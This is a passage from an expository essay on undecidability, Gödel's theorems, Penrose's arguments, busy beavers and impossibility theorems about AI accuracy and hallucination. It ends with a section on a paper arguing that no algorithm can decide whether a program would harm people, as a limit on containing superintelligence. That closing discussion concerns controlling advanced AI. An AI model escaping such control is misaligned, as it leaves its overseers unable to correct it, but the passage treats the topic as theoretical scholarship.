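A different argument for claim 3 needs no new physics. In *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully*, Highfield (2026) points out that digital computers work with a finite set of numbers, while quantities in nature vary continuously. Tiny differences grow rapidly in a chaotic system, so rounding might make a simulation completely wrong. Highfield, a science writer, draws on work by the computational scientist Peter Coveney with Bruce Boghosian and Hongyan Wang on the generalised Bernoulli map. This map takes a number between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a constant, keeps only the part after the decimal point, and repeats.

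The problem is easiest to see when the constant is 2 and the numbers are in binary. Doubling a binary number moves its digits one place to the left, and the rule then discards any digit that has crossed the point. Starting from 0.1011, the next values are 0.011, 0.11, 0.1 and 0, and the sequence then stays at 0. A typical real number has infinitely many digits, so its values never settle down under the true map, but a computer that stores a fixed number of digits always reaches 0. Highfield says that using more digits only postpones this. With other constants, the simulation may look plausible and still give significantly wrong results.

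This is a useful warning to people who run simulations with standard computer arithmetic, but it does not show that the map is uncomputable. A program can choose the number of digits to suit the task, and a Turing machine has room for as many as the task requires. A program that follows the doubling map for a thousand steps will get the correct answer if it starts with a thousand more digits than it needs at the end.

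The comparison with the brain also assumes that the brain makes use of infinitely many digits. In principle, the digits of a single continuous quantity could encode the answers to every instance of the halting problem, and a device that could store and read that quantity exactly would solve a problem that no Turing machine can. But thermal motion of molecules makes the voltages in a neuron fluctuate constantly, and these fluctuations swamp all but the first few digits. They would also make a brain restarted from the same state soon diverge from its first run. A simulation only has to behave as the brain might have behaved, with the right probabilities, rather than reproduce one particular run. For the doubling map, adding a random digit at the end at each step keeps the simulated values from getting stuck at zero and gives them the statistics of the true map.

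Hagan and colleagues also consider whether analogue processes could be a source of non-computation. They reject this idea for synapses, the junctions between neurons, arguing that neurons release their chemical signals in separate packets rather than in continuously varying amounts.

Highfield mentions that the brain runs on about 20 watts while AI increasingly relies on server farms that draw gigawatts. This difference may be a good reason to build analogue hardware, but it concerns how much energy a computation uses, not whether the computation is possible. He mainly argues against the idea that a digital computer could be conscious, and that argument depends on consciousness requiring a faithful copy of the brain's dynamics.

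### From undecidable questions to uncomputable physics

*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (Faizal, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) applies Gödel's theorem to the universe itself. It treats a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system with finitely many axioms from which physicists would derive everything else, including space and time. Such a system would contain arithmetic and would presumably be consistent, so it could not prove some true statements. The paper says that these correspond to physical facts, such as the detailed states of particular black holes. It concludes that a complete theory must also contain a non-algorithmic part, so it adds a "truth predicate", a list of further truths that no program could generate. It maintains that this predicate is realised in nature just as the geometry of general relativity is. Since any simulation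 runs on an algorithm, the paper infers that the universe can't be a simulation.

They support this with results about undecidable problems in physics. For example, no program can decide for every quantum material whether there is a gap between its lowest energy level and the next, or for every system of many particles whether it will reach thermal equilibrium.

The argument is mistaken because a computer can simulate a system without being able to predict everything about it. The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, is a grid of cells that turn on and off by a few fixed rules. No program can tell for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out, because patterns in the game can imitate any Turing machine. Yet a computer can run any pattern, step by step, for as long as one likes. In the same way, a universe could follow computable laws at every step while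 many general questions about its entire future remained undecidable. The results about energy gaps and thermal equilibrium concern idealised systems of unlimited size. For any finite piece of material, a computer can calculate the energy levels to any accuracy.

*Uncomputability and physical law* (2013) gives an example of the same distinction. Physicists would like the shortest possible description of all the laws of nature, but the paper shows that no general method can find shortest descriptions. Suppose that a program of length ℓ could work out, for any number, the length of the shortest program that prints it. A slightly longer program could then use it to find and print the smallest number that needs a program longer than ℓ plus a billion. This is a contradiction, because the program that prints the number is shorter than that. So physicists may never be able to prove that their theory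 is the most concise one, even though the theory could be a short program that any computer can run.

The rest of the argument is no stronger. Faizal and colleagues do not derive any black-hole state that corresponds to a Gödel sentence. Their truth predicate is uncomputable because they define it that way, and they offer no observation that requires such a predicate. They also say that the Lucas–Penrose argument shows that non-algorithmic understanding can reach truths beyond formal proof, and they interpret objective reduction as an instance of their non-algorithmic layer acting. Their paper therefore gives no independent support for Penrose's reading of Gödel's theorem.

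### What would follow if Penrose were right

If the brain uses an uncomputable process, no digital computer can fully simulate it, whatever its speed or memory. The quantum computers that engineers now build also can't, because they follow standard quantum theory, which is computable.

But Penrose thinks the process is physical, and he does not attribute it to a soul or anything else that only living people could have. On his account, gravity makes superpositions collapse wherever they contain enough mass, and brains have evolved a way to exploit this. Engineers who understood how could try to build a device that does the same, from microtubules or some other material, and connect it to an ordinary computer. Microtubules assemble themselves from tubulin, and researchers already study them outside cells. Claim 3 would therefore limit machines that only run programs, but not every artificial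 device. At present nobody could design a device that exploits the collapse, because nobody has written down the law it would have to use.

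## What undecidability limits in everyday computing

Undecidability limits the computers people already have, whether or not the brain uses uncomputable physics. A short extension of Turing's proof about the halting problem shows that no tool can check every program for correctness, security holes or almost anything else users care about, although few programmers need a tool that handles every possible program.

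### Rice's theorem

Rice (1953) proved the general result in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. He wrote about sets of numbers, but the result also applies directly to programs.

Rice's theorem applies to any property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input, including whether it outputs anything at all. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no single program can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has the property.

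Take sorting as an example. Suppose someone had written a tool that could tell whether any given program sorts every list correctly. For any program M and input x, one could then write this:

```
Wrapper(list):
    run M on x and ignore the result
    return Sort(list)
```

If M halts on x, Wrapper goes on to the second line and sorts every list correctly. If M runs for ever on x, Wrapper never gets to the second line and sorts nothing. Applying the tool to Wrapper would therefore reveal whether M halts on x, so the tool would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. For another property, replace Sort with a program that has that property. (If a program that never outputs anything already has it, the proof uses the opposite property.)

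No tool can therefore find every bug in every program without ever raising a false alarm. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a loop, or what the program does within a fixed time. For example, one can learn whether a program halts within a million steps by running it for that many steps.

People can't check every program either. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a 25-state Turing machine that goes through the even numbers above 2 and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that no such number exists. Anyone who could tell whether any given program halts could settle the conjecture by reading this machine's table of 50 instructions.

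### Restricted programs and "don't know"

Rice's theorem rules out a tool that accepts every program, always gives an answer and is always right. Engineers get useful tools by giving up one of these requirements.

A termination checker sometimes reports "don't know" so that its other answers can always be right. It looks for a whole number that gets smaller each time a loop repeats and can't fall below zero. If a loop subtracts 1 from a whole number until it reaches zero, that number qualifies, and the checker reports that the loop ends. Another loop might halve a number if it is even, triple it and add 1 if it is odd, and stop at 1. The Collatz conjecture is that this loop ends for every positive whole number. Proving it is notoriously hard, and the checker will report "don't know".

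Type systems restrict the programs instead. In many programming languages, the compiler rejects a program unless it can confirm that the program will never do something like multiply a number by a piece of text. It therefore rejects some harmless programs, such as one that contains such a multiplication only in a branch that never runs. The programmer then has to rewrite a few lines, which is usually worthwhile because the check rules out a whole class of errors.

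Coq, a program for writing and checking proofs that its developers have renamed Rocq, rejects any function that calls itself unless each call works on a smaller part of the input. Every function it accepts therefore halts, but it also rejects some that always halt. A variant of Turing's argument shows that any language in which every program halts must leave out some programs that always halt.

When a program has to be correct, programmers can write a proof along with it. A computer then only has to check the proof line by line, which is a decidable task. In 2009 a team in Australia published a machine-checked proof that the code of seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. Rice's theorem did not prevent this, because the team did not need a method for arbitrary programs, only a proof for one they had written with the proof in mind.

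Turing's theorem rules out a program that decides whether every program halts, but it doesn't prevent a large language model from writing a proof that one particular program halts, which a proof checker can then confirm. The guarantee would come from the checker, just as it does when a person writes the proof. Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, overlook this difference when they argue from the halting problem that large language models are "incapable in principle of delivering guarantees". They are right that a model may produce a confident claim that some code terminates without having verified it.

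### What finiteness changes

The halting problem is undecidable for Turing machines, which have unlimited tape. A real computer has a fixed amount of memory, and so a fixed number of possible states. If it receives no input and runs for more steps than it has states, it must have repeated a state and will cycle forever. An observer with enough memory could therefore decide whether any program on that computer halts.

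This is almost useless in practice, because a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has so many possible states that their number takes about 39 billion digits to write down. Engineers do use the method, which they call model checking, for systems with few enough states, such as a circuit or the rules by which two devices exchange messages. For ordinary software, the method would eventually give an answer because the computer's memory is finite, but it would take far too long.

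Human lives are finite too, and the philosopher Tim Maudlin uses this against Penrose. Maudlin (1995), in *Between The Motion And The Act*, quotes a passage from *Shadows of the Mind* according to which a computer-controlled robot's lack of consciousness ought to reveal itself in a long enough interrogation. If so, a mathematician sitting at a keyboard could type answers that no computer could reliably produce. Maudlin's reply is as follows:

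1. Penrose could not understand a sentence that takes 100,000 years to pronounce. So there is a limit to the length of the questions he can answer.
2. Only finitely many questions are shorter than that limit. A follow-up question makes no difference if one counts the whole conversation up to that point as a single question.
3. A computer could therefore contain a table with Penrose's own answer to every question. It would understand nothing, but no interrogator could tell its answers from his.

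Maudlin's table also strengthens Boyer's objection to Lucas, that a program could reproduce everything a person does in a lifetime. The table includes answers to questions nobody will ever ask, so it covers what the person could have done as well as what they did.

Penrose had considered a similar objection in his book. He replied that the real issue is how people or computers know which statements are true, and he conceded that a computer might produce the right output by chance, though the odds against it were enormous. Maudlin finds the appeal to chance puzzling, because a computer that looks up stored answers does not depend on luck. He also considers an interrogation that goes on forever, with questions of any length. Penrose himself would fail that test, because if someone gave him a complete description of his own brain, he would die long before he finished reading it. An accurate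 simulation of him would do the same.

So no finite record of behaviour can show that the person or machine that produced it is non-computable, even if that is true. Maudlin imagines a super-mathematician who finds out whether every whole number is the sum of four squares by checking all of them. No Turing machine can finish infinitely many checks, but a program can print the same answer, "yes", because there is an ordinary proof. Even if the brain used physics that silicon cannot reproduce (claim 3), a computer might still match what a person says and does.

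Maudlin accepts that nobody could build the table. If questions could be up to 1,000 characters long, drawn from a set of 30 characters, it would need about 10¹⁴⁷⁷ entries. Even if all but one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ were gibberish, 10⁴⁷⁷ would remain, whereas the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Somebody would also have to know the answers to fill in the table. The argument therefore refutes the claim that computers can never match a person's behaviour, but it doesn't help engineers build one that does. They would need a program vastly shorter than the table, and they can find out whether they can write one only by trying.

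### A sequence that Peano arithmetic cannot follow

A separate question is how often people encounter statements that the standard axioms can't settle. Goodstein's theorem, which is true but can't be proved in Peano arithmetic, is one of the simplest known examples.

A Goodstein sequence starts with a whole number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way until no number larger than 2 appears. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1. The next step writes the result in terms of 3 in the same way, replaces every 3 with a 4, and subtracts 1, and so on. The table shows the sequence starting from 3. Its last column replaces the base with the infinite ordinal ω.

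| Base | Number | Written in that base | With ω for the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 + 1 | ω + 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | ω |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once the base is 4, the number is smaller than the base, so changing the base has no effect and only the subtraction is left. The sequence reaches 0 after five steps.

The sequence from 4 begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83. It also reaches 0, but only after 3 × 2<sup>402,653,211</sup> − 3 steps, a number with about 121 million digits.

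The ordinals explain why every such sequence ends. Changing the base doesn't change the ordinal, and subtracting 1 makes it smaller. The number 4, for example, is 2² and has the ordinal ω<sup>ω</sup>. The next number, 26, is larger, but it is 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2, so its ordinal is only ω² × 2 + ω × 2 + 2. Ordinals can't keep decreasing forever, so the sequence must reach 0.

The ordinals in this proof can be as large as any finite tower of powers of ω, such as ω<sup>ω<sup>ω</sup></sup>. Gentzen used the principle that these ordinals can't decrease forever to prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic can also derive its own consistency if Goodstein's theorem is added as an assumption. By Gödel's second theorem, Peano arithmetic therefore can't prove Goodstein's theorem, assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

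Peano arithmetic can prove that the Goodstein sequence starting from any particular number ends, but it can't prove the general statement that they all end. A programmer who wrote a program to print these sequences wouldn't notice this limit in practice, because even the run from 4 would outlast the universe. People prove the general statement by reasoning about ordinals, and a computer can check that proof too.

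### Busy beavers

Set theory is much stronger than Peano arithmetic and easily proves Goodstein's theorem. Researchers test its limits by looking for the smallest Turing machine whose halting it can neither prove nor disprove.

The mathematician Tibor Radó introduced the Busy Beaver game in 1962. In this game, every Turing machine with n states and two symbols starts on a blank tape. Some of the machines halt and the rest run forever. The nth Busy Beaver value, S(n), is the largest number of steps that any halting machine takes. No program can compute S(n) for every n, because such a program would solve the halting problem for blank tapes. A machine with n states that has run for more than S(n) steps will never halt.

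Some individual values of S(n) can still be proved. The first four are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1963 Radó called the four-state case "entirely hopeless at present", and Allen Brady solved it twenty years later. In 1990 Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove that S(5) is 47,176,870, but an online collaboration did so in 2024. Blanchard and colleagues report that most of its members had no academic post and that the contributor who completed the proof goes by the name mxdys.

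The proof covers 181,385,789 machines. Since no program can decide for every machine whether it halts, the collaboration wrote many programs that each recognise one kind of behaviour and report "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown". These programs decided all but 13 machines, which needed individual proofs. One of the 13 settles into a loop only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps. Coq checks the whole proof, including the programs, in about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), the collaboration's monthly bulletin, volunteers finished translating the proof into Lean, another proof checker, in July 2026, after one of them used the AI model Claude for most of the work.

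Six-state machines are much harder to analyze. One of them, called Antihydra, in effect starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down. It halts once it has met more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. A calculation that treats odd and even as coin tosses puts the chance that it ever halts at about 1 in 10<sup>224,394,395</sup>, but nobody has proved that it never does. On 30 September 2026, 797 six-state machines were still listed as unsolved. BusyBeaverWiki attributes much of that month's progress to AI solvers.

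Nobody knows whether set theory can settle all of these. The smallest machine that it is known to be unable to settle has 215 states. This machine goes through all proofs in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice (the omission makes no difference here), and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZF is consistent, the machine runs for ever, but by Gödel's second theorem ZF cannot prove that it does. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* credits Vladimir Reshetnikov with this machine and dates it to 21 October 2026. The record was 7,910 states in 2016 and 432 in August 2025, and people working with ChatGPT found some of the machines in between. Referees have not reviewed the latest result, but it comes with a machine-checked proof that anyone can run.

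It follows that ZF can't prove the value of S(215), although that value is a definite whole number. A machine with 215 states has at most 430 instructions, far fewer than an ordinary phone app, so independence does not require a large program. The threshold may be even lower. Scott Aaronson has conjectured that ZF can't prove the value of S(20) and that Peano arithmetic can't prove the value of S(10). But people designed the machines known to be independent for that purpose, mostly by having them search for contradictions in set theory. Software that sorts invoices or steers a robot doesn't normally depend on whether set theory is consistent. Antihydra suggests that a small program is more likely to raise a question that no one can answer yet.

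People have no advantage over machines here. Mathematicians who say that the 215-state machine never halts are relying on their belief that ZF is consistent. They believe this partly because the accepted axioms of set theory have produced no known contradiction in more than a century of work. A programmer can also give a computer the consistency of ZF as an axiom.

### The cost of finding proofs

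In March 1956 Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about a different kind of limit. He described a machine that takes a formula of logic and a number n and determines whether the formula has a proof of at most n symbols. Such a machine is easy to design, because there are only finitely many strings of at most n symbols and it can check each one. Gödel wanted to know how fast the number of steps must grow as n increases if the machine uses the best possible method.

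Gödel thought that if the number of steps grew only in proportion to n or n², the consequences would be of the greatest importance. Mathematicians could choose an n so large that a longer proof would be of no use to them, and let the machine search. If it found nothing, they would have no reason to think further about the problem. Apart from choosing axioms, a machine could then do all their work on yes-or-no questions, even though the general problem of provability is undecidable. So Gödel did not think this was ruled out by his theorems, which Lucas and Penrose rely on.

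Checking every string is impractical. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 symbols, which is a short length for a proof. A computer that had checked a billion billion strings every second since the Big Bang would have finished those of 20 symbols and would still be working on those of 21. Running time therefore stops a search for proofs long before undecidability does. Even if a theorem has a proof of a few pages from the usual axioms, the search may never reach it.

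Whether a much faster method exists is essentially the P versus NP question, which computer scientists formulated in the early 1970s. P is the class of problems that a program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size n, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. Finding a proof of at most n symbols is in NP, because checking a proof is quick. It is also among the hardest problems in NP, so if it were in P, every other problem in NP would be too.

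Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, in which case no method of this kind exists, but they are a long way from proving it. A related problem is computing the permanent, which is found by multiplying and adding the entries of a square table of numbers. Researchers expect the work to grow exponentially with the number of rows, n. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson says the recent result that excites him most is a proof that computing the permanent takes at least on the order of n² log log n operations, barely more than the number of entries in the table.

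An answer to the P versus NP question might matter less in practice than Gödel hoped. A method that took n¹⁰⁰ steps would prove that P equals NP but would be too slow to use. If the two classes differ, it follows only that every method is slow on some inputs, so here too many particular cases may still be solvable in practice. Chip designers routinely use programs that solve very large instances of problems as hard as any in NP. This works because the instances that come up in chip design have a structure that the programs can exploit.

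Mathematicians find proofs that are far too long for an exhaustive search, by recognising patterns, borrowing methods from other problems and breaking a question into parts. But to escape the limit, they would have to find every reasonably short proof that exists, and nobody has reason to think they can. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, may have a hundred-page proof that mathematicians have missed for almost three centuries. A program can also search cleverly, and how well it does so compared with a person has to be tested by experiment. The arguments of Lucas and Penrose do not address that comparison, because they concern a mind with unlimited time.

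## Impossibility theorems about AI systems

Several recent papers apply Gödel's and Turing's methods directly to AI systems. Most of the proofs are valid, but each depends on a strict definition of a word such as "accurate" or "hallucination", and the conclusion often fails under a looser definition that would still satisfy most users. The papers' titles can therefore suggest a broader limit on machine intelligence than the proofs establish.

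### A program that an accurate system cannot certify

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, consider AI systems that may either answer a question or reply "don't know". They define three properties:

- A system is **accurate** if it never gives a false answer. It may reply "don't know" as often as it likes. If it uses randomness, every answer that it has any chance of giving must be correct.
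- A group of people **trust** a system if each of them assumes that it is accurate. They may have a proof of this or only a long record of correct answers, and they may be mistaken.
- A system reasons at **human level** if it has at least some chance of solving every problem to which a person has a provably correct solution.

Their theorem is that no system can have all three. The main proof uses the task of checking whether a program is "well-behaved", meaning that it halts on every input. Let A be an AI system that does this task. Suppose for now that A uses no randomness and always replies in the end. One can then write this:

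```
Gödel_program:
    if A(Gödel_program) outputs "well-behaved", loop for ever
    otherwise, return 0
```

The argument has three steps:

1. If A outputs "well-behaved", Gödel_program loops forever and the answer is false. An accurate A therefore never gives this answer.
2. Since A gives some other reply, Gödel_program returns 0 and halts. It is well-behaved.
3. A person who trusts A can follow steps 1 and 2 and conclude that Gödel_program is well-behaved. A can't give that answer, so it does not reason at human level.

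Gödel_program is nearly the same as Contrary, the program in the proof that the halting problem is undecidable. TestHalt had to answer yes or no, and that proof showed that no such program can exist. A can exist because it may also answer "don't know", and it has to give that answer for Gödel_program.

In this simple version, nobody needs to trust A, because Gödel_program halts just after A does, so anyone can run it and watch. The full proof removes this option. There, Gödel_program takes a program P and a text T, which is supposed to be a complete record of A's work on P, and checks the record step by step. If the record is genuine and ends with "well-behaved", Gödel_program runs P with P and T as inputs and returns the word "Not" followed by P's output. Otherwise it returns 0.

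If A is accurate, this version always halts, because it runs only programs that A has certified. But if A certified Gödel_program itself, someone could run Gödel_program on its own text and the record of that certification. Its output would then have to be "Not" followed by that same output, which is impossible, so it would never halt. Nobody can check every input by running the program, so here a person does need to trust A. The proof also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes never reply, because Gödel_program only reads records and never has to wait for A.

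Another version of the theorem applies even to computers with limited memory. Whether a program halts within T steps is decidable. Yet for any T, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that does not halt within T steps if A is accurate. A must reply "don't know" about this program unless A itself runs for nearly T steps. A person who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program does not halt within T steps, however large T is. Panigrahy and Sharan turn this into a problem of finding a route on a map, where each point is a state of the program and each road is one step of its run.

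### Relaxing accuracy

Panigrahy and Sharan also consider systems that may sometimes be wrong. They call a randomised system calibrated if, whenever it has some chance of answering "halts" about a program, that chance is within 0.25 of the probability that the program halts. The same must hold for "does not halt".

A program designed to defeat such a system repeatedly runs A on the program's own text and compares how often A answers "halts" with how often a fair coin lands heads. It continues until it can tell with 99 per cent reliability which is more frequent. If "halts" is more frequent, the program loops forever. Otherwise, it halts. Let p be the probability that A answers "halts".

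- If p is above 0.5, the program halts at most 1 per cent of the time, so p is too high.
- If p is exactly 0.5, the comparison usually never ends. The program halts at most 10 per cent of the time, and p is again too high.
- If p is between 0 and 0.5, the program halts at least 99 per cent of the time, so p is too low.

That leaves p = 0. The program then halts at least 99 per cent of the time, and A never gives that answer. (The theorem states that A always replies "don't know". This is slightly too strong, since the definition would also let A answer "does not halt" a fifth of the time.)

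This kind of calibration is much stricter than the ordinary kind. A weather forecaster is calibrated in the ordinary sense if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, even if she is badly wrong about a particular day. Similarly, an AI system that was calibrated in the ordinary sense over a large collection of programs could be wrong about the program above and still be calibrated.

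### Who can solve the problem

The definition of human-level reasoning requires a system to solve every problem that a person can provably solve. A system that settled Goldbach's conjecture and designed new drugs would fall short of human level if it returned "don't know" about Gödel_program. Panigrahy and Sharan accept that an accurate, trusted system might still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They suggest that programs that call the AI system may not be far-fetched once such systems are general-purpose. That is plausible, but a person would normally have to deliberately write a program that requests a verdict on itself and then does the opposite.

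The person's advantage over A comes only from assuming that A is accurate. As in Putnam's objection to Lucas, a person who doesn't assume this can prove only that if A is accurate, Gödel_program is well-behaved, and A may be able to prove that too. If a programmer gives a second machine the axiom "A is accurate", it can print that Gödel_program is well-behaved. The second machine could even be a copy of A with that one axiom added. In reply to a similar suggestion, Panigrahy and Sharan point out that one can then write a new Gödel_program against the improved system, but a third machine could solve that one in the same way. The theorem therefore separates a system from anyone or anything outside it that can take its accuracy as given, whether a person or another machine.

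We can set a similar problem for a person. Suppose a program emails its own text to a mathematician called Alice, with the question "Will this program halt?", and waits a week. If she replies "yes" within the week, it loops forever, and otherwise it halts. If Alice never makes a false statement, she can't reply "yes" in time, so the program halts. Colleagues who trust her can conclude this on the first day, and so can a computer that has "Alice is accurate" as an axiom. This doesn't show that Alice is less intelligent than her colleagues, just as Whiteley's sentence about Lucas didn't show that Lucas was less intelligent than other people.

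Panigrahy and Sharan write that they are not trying to show a gap between human reasoning and all AI systems, and that human reasoning is itself prone to error. Their theorem is close to the part of Penrose's first argument that his critics accepted. Both allow that a machine could match human reasoning and make mistakes, or match it and be accurate without anyone knowing.

### Proofs that language models must hallucinate

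A language model is said to hallucinate when it produces a plausible statement that is false or made up. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, set out to prove that no language model can avoid this. Since truth about the real world is hard to define formally, they replace it with a function f that assigns exactly one correct output to every possible input. A model hallucinates if its output differs from f for any input at all. The proof goes like this:

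1. List all the language models of some type, at every stage of their training, as h<sub>0</sub>, h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub> and so on. For example, the list could contain every model whose running time grows no faster than a power of the length of the input.
2. List all possible inputs as s<sub>0</sub>, s<sub>1</sub>, s<sub>2</sub> and so on.
3. Define f(s<sub>0</sub>) as some text other than what h<sub>0</sub> outputs for s<sub>0</sub>, f(s<sub>1</sub>) as some text other than what h<sub>1</sub> outputs for s<sub>1</sub>, and so on.

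Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one input. Xu and colleagues strengthen this result by choosing f(s<sub>i</sub>) to differ from the outputs of all the models from h<sub>0</sub> to h<sub>i</sub>, so h<sub>k</sub> is wrong about every input from s<sub>k</sub> onwards.

The stronger theorem shows that f has little to do with facts. If f described the questions people ask, every language model would be wrong about all but finitely many of them. It is like an answer key that an examiner writes after reading the candidates' papers, which no human candidate could pass either. Xu and colleagues argue that real models must hallucinate too, because the paper's formal world is part of the real one. But this would follow only for a real subject whose correct answers happened to differ from the models' answers as f does. The theorem also doesn't identify any answers that machines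 can't compute. Since f is computable, some program outside the list reproduces it perfectly.

The definition also counts most cautious replies as hallucinations. If f gives a date as the correct output, "I don't know" differs from it just as much as a wrong date does.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the mathematics but dispute the practical conclusion. They strengthen the mathematical result by proving that there can be a single standard of correctness that every language model fails. But a model can be wrong about infinitely many inputs and still almost never be wrong in use. For example, there are infinitely many inputs of more than a billion characters, but people will almost never enter one. Suzuki and colleagues prove that with enough good training data, a suitable training method and some knowledge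 of how long inputs tend to be, the probability of a hallucination can be made as small as one likes. They conclude that if a model hallucinates often, the cause is the data or the algorithm.

Their theorem shows that the diagonal argument isn't the obstacle to ending hallucination, but it doesn't guarantee that real models will stop hallucinating. It assumes nothing about patterns in language or in the facts, so in the worst case a model would have to be trained on nearly every likely question, which could take far more data than anyone can collect.

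Suzuki and colleagues also explain why Gödel's theorem does not force a model to say anything false. ZFC neither proves nor disproves the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. A model asked whether the hypothesis is true can correctly reply that ZFC does not settle it.

The survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) repeats the diagonal argument and adds one from the halting problem. A model that must answer 1 or 0 when asked whether a given program halts will be wrong about infinitely many programs. If it were wrong about only finitely many, someone could store the corrections in a table, and the model and the table together would solve the halting problem.

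This argument is better than the diagonal one, because the halting problem is a real question that nobody designed to defeat language models. But it works only if the model has to answer 1 or 0. A model that can reply "don't know" can avoid giving any false answers, as a termination checker does. Mohsin and colleagues object that a refusal reveals incompleteness, which is true, but a refusal is not a false answer.

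They also point out that a finite model can't store an unlimited number of unrelated facts, such as dates and the details of obscure people's lives. This limit probably has more to do with the false statements that users see, but it is unrelated to Gödel's theorems and applies equally to people and libraries.

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, proves something narrower than the title suggests. The paper treats the parts of a model as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge and each competing to influence the answer. When they compete over a fact that they all hold, no method of combining their reports can meet four conditions at once:

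- Each part reports its knowledge truthfully.
- The combined answer is no more confident than the reports justify.
- Every relevant part has a reason to take part.
- The answer is the best that the available knowledge allows.

"Hallucination" here means excess confidence, which can accompany a correct answer. Karpowicz gives the example of a model that knows two countries were negotiating a trade agreement but doesn't know the outcome. The model could say exactly that. Karpowicz counts this answer as a sacrifice because users may find it unsatisfying, but it isn't a hallucination in the ordinary sense.

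The proofs come from economics and probability theory. Karpowicz compares the result with Gödel's theorem only as a speculative analogy, and states that the result does not prove that every model or every query must fail. The paper also describes an argument by Banerjee and colleagues (2024) that relies more on Gödel. They argue that a language model can't verify its own answers because its training data are incomplete. This confuses Gödel's sense of incompleteness with the ordinary one, since training data are incomplete only because they leave facts out.

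Statistics is more useful than logic for estimating how often models hallucinate. Karpowicz credits Kalai and Vempala with proving in 2024 that a calibrated model must hallucinate at a rate no lower than the fraction of facts that appeared exactly once in its training data. Engineers can lower that rate, for example by letting the model look facts up.

### Do real models meet the conditions?

Two papers from 2026 apply incompleteness to generative models, which are AI systems that produce text, images or other data. In *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, Majumdar (2026) considers a series of ever larger systems. Let U(n) be the probability that the nth system can solve a task drawn at random from some fixed collection. Majumdar assumes that a larger system can do everything a smaller one could, so U(n) never falls. Because U(n) is a probability,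 it also can't exceed 1, so the gain from one system to the next, U(n + 1) − U(n), must shrink towards zero.

This is correct but not very informative. A series of systems that solved 50 per cent of tasks, then 75, then 87.5 and so on would show diminishing returns in this sense while approaching 100 per cent. The theorem doesn't show where progress stops or how soon the gains become small. Its assumptions are also doubtful for real models, since a new version sometimes fails at things the old one could do, and people keep inventing new tasks.

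Majumdar's second argument treats the reasoning of each AI system as a consistent formal system that contains enough arithmetic. Rosser's version of the first theorem then gives a statement that the formal system can neither prove nor refute. Majumdar infers that the AI system can't solve the corresponding task at all. As written, this doesn't follow, because formal proof may not be the only way the AI system solves tasks. The conclusion would follow only if the AI system had no other way to settle a question of arithmetic, such as adopting a new axiom.

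The consistency condition is a more basic problem. A language model may assert a statement in response to one prompt and deny it in response to another, and it may make mistakes in long calculations. The statements such a model asserts do not form a consistent system that contains arithmetic, so Gödel's theorem does not apply to them.

Buono (2026) concedes much of this in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, a draft by an independent researcher. Buono argues that every finite system of rules that is coherent (consistent) and expressive enough to represent statements about its own derivations has a theorem about its own limits that it can't produce. Buono applies this to AI systems, legal systems and economic models. But in an appendix on language models, Buono accepts that a model is coherent only within a single run, that practical models probably aren't expressive enough, and that people have the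 same limit if one models their mathematics as a finite system.

Buono's answer is to combine the language model with a proof checker such as Lean, which does meet the conditions. A proof checker with fixed axioms is incomplete whether a mathematician or a model writes the proofs. The limit comes from the axioms, and either the mathematician or the model can propose new ones. The draft also wrongly claims that a program can decide whether a statement is derivable by listing all derivations. This method gives an answer only when the statement is derivable, and the error matters to the draft's argument.

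A model gains nothing useful by being inconsistent. Gödel's theorem may not apply to an inconsistent model, but Turing's does, because it covers all programs, including those whose outputs contradict one another. No language model will correctly answer every question about whether a program halts. This is a slightly different form of claim 1, and it doesn't distinguish models from people.

### Checking programs for harm

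Some impossibility theorems are about people's ability to control AI. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues ask whether anyone could safely confine a machine far more intelligent than any person. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program on that input would harm people.

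The proof works like the one for Rice's theorem, with a harmful action in place of the sorting step.

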